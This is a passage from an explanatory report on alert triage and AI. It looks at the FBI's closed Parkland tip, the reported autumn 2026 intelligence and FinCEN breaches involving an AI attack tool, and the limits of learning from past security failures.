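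On 5 January 2018, a woman close to Cruz's family called the line and described his guns, his desire to kill people and the risk that he would attack a school. PBS's *FBI official we clearly should have done more in Florida shooting* reports that the operator searched the FBI's databases and found the closed tip from Mississippi. She consulted her supervisor, and they closed the call as having "no lead value", according to Bowdich's testimony, quoted in The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting*. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

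Under the FBI's own rules, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office, according to the bureau's statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*. They did not send it to any field office or local police force. Bowdich told senators that the operator and supervisor had discussed that the local police had already been informed, which may have led them to think someone else was dealing with it. But the two gave differing accounts of their conversation, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), so the reason for the closure remains uncertain.

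The Justice Department has since disclosed that the FBI uses AI to help sort tips, so that staff see the most urgent ones first. Better sorting would probably have made no difference to the January call, because a person answered it, recorded an explicit warning and found the earlier tip. To change the outcome, software would have had to flag the decision to close the call, for example by holding open any tip that described a named person, a gun and a threat to a school.

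The operator had already consulted a second person, so another opinion would have helped only if it was independent of the first two. If software held 1% of all contacts for a separate team, that team would have 15,000 reviews a year at the 2017 volume, or about 41 a day, which seems manageable. To know whether this would work, the FBI would need to test how many harmless tips look as serious as the January call and how many serious tips the software would fail to hold. A model trained on past decisions could have made matters worse by learning from the closed Mississippi tip to treat a warning about Cruz as worthless.

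Even a correct referral might not have prevented the shooting. Agents in Miami would have had 40 days to investigate, but nobody can know what they would have found or whether they would have had legal grounds to intervene.

### What the public knows about the autumn 2026 breaches

On 24 November 2026, the *New York Times* reported a breach of an unclassified system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information, such as social media posts. The agencies included the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Hours later, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, acknowledged a breach of its own.

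| | CIA and ODNI | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | ODNI reported no disruption to critical capabilities or classified systems | Intruders accessed a limited subset of systems, and FinCEN took some offline |
| Reports from unnamed sources | The agencies identified the access, which began weeks before it became public; the intruders used an AI tool called ARTEX | Investigators had no evidence by 25 November of a breach of its company-ownership databases |
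| Not disclosed | How the intruders got in, and whether an alert fired | How they got in, how long they stayed, and whether an alert fired |

Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports, citing CNN's sources, that the CIA and ODNI identified the unauthorised access. This is the nearest thing to evidence about detection, but it doesn't show whether an alert worked, an analyst noticed something odd or staff followed up a tip from outside. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* says the breach took place several weeks before it became public, but the agencies may have known about it for part of that time and kept quiet.

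News outlets also disagree about whether the attackers took data. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that they did, whereas IBTimes UK writes that officials haven't disclosed this. Two people familiar with the breach told the *New York Times* that early signs pointed to China. No agency has publicly attributed the breach.

According to iProUP's *Qué se sabe del hackeo a la CIA y al Tesoro* (2026), FinCEN extended deadlines for reports due from 18 November onwards. The extension suggests that the disruption had begun at least six days before the public announcement, but it doesn't show when the intruders entered or when anyone noticed them.

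The evidence for the use of agentic attack tools is a press report about the intelligence agencies' system. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that, according to *New York Times* sources, officials believed the hackers had used ARTEX. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’* is about FinCEN and mentions ARTEX only in describing the earlier breach. CISA's November notice covers ARTEX but names no agencies, so it can't confirm or rule out the link.

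The method of attack affects how much time analysts have for triage. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reports that the FBI had warned on 13 November that attackers using ARTEX had in some cases gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. If the intruders moved that fast at the CIA, an alert that waited four hours in a queue would have reached an analyst too late to stop them gaining such access. Faster triage could then have helped, but only if the monitoring tools had raised an alert.

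An inquiry could answer this by establishing when the first trace of the intruders appeared in a log, whether any tool flagged it, whether software or a person closed the alert, and how long containment took. These facts are also missing in the Medicare case. Until officials publish them, the autumn breaches can't support an argument for or against AI triage. The Computer Crime Research Center's *String of US Federal Breaches Widens* (2026) cautions that most of the reporting rests on anonymous sources and brief statements, so even the basic account may change.

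### What an inquiry can't count

Investigators start with a known attack and work back to the warnings it caused. The Irish alerts look unmistakable in a table that contains nothing else, but staff saw them among the antivirus software's other reports that week. Hindsight can also make people look better. If Big Yellow Taxi had raised another false alarm, the State Department's analysts would have lost a holiday weekend because of its decision, and no inquiry would have praised their thoroughness.

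Correctly closed alerts almost never become cases. In the earlier worked example, a typical alert in the filtered queue had about a 1% chance of being real. An analyst who closed 100 of them unread would be right about 99 times, and only the one mistake might lead to an inquiry. A single disaster therefore can't show whether an analyst's general approach was reasonable, though that doesn't excuse careless closures. The FBI's tip line received about 1.5 million contacts in a year, but the public accounts concern two tips and don't show how many equally alarming calls staff forwarded correctly or closed without any harm following.

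Unnoticed misses are even harder to study. The other 21 organisations in the Microsoft case had apparently noticed nothing before State's discovery. They were identified as victims because State had paid for the relevant log, written a rule for it and followed up a moderate alert. Otherwise, the email theft might have continued undetected for months, leaving researchers no case to study.

Published cases overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, and PwC describes the attackers in Ireland as noisy even before they encrypted anything. An intruder who reads an official's mail has no reason to reveal it, so lessons from the Irish attack may be a poor guide to catching the state attackers who most concern a foreign ministry.

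Secrecy also limits the available detail. The Cyber Safety Review Board attributes many of its facts to anonymised sources, and PwC's report was published with the hospitals' names redacted. According to WGCU News (2018), the FBI sent a letter to Florida's commission on the Parkland shooting instead of testifying in person, and the letter arrived more than two weeks after officials said they had sent it. Such gaps make it hard for outsiders to check an agency's explanation of its own mistake.

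The organisations involved could test the effect of AI more directly by replaying their records. The State Department, for instance, could give an AI system all its alerts from May and June 2023, without marking the real ones, and measure how many harmless alerts it escalated along with the attack. The department would have to disguise the dates and the rule's name, Big Yellow Taxi, because a recent language model may have been trained on accounts of the case. It would also need analysts who didn't recognise the case, because even if the AI identified the attack, someone would still have to be convinced to act.
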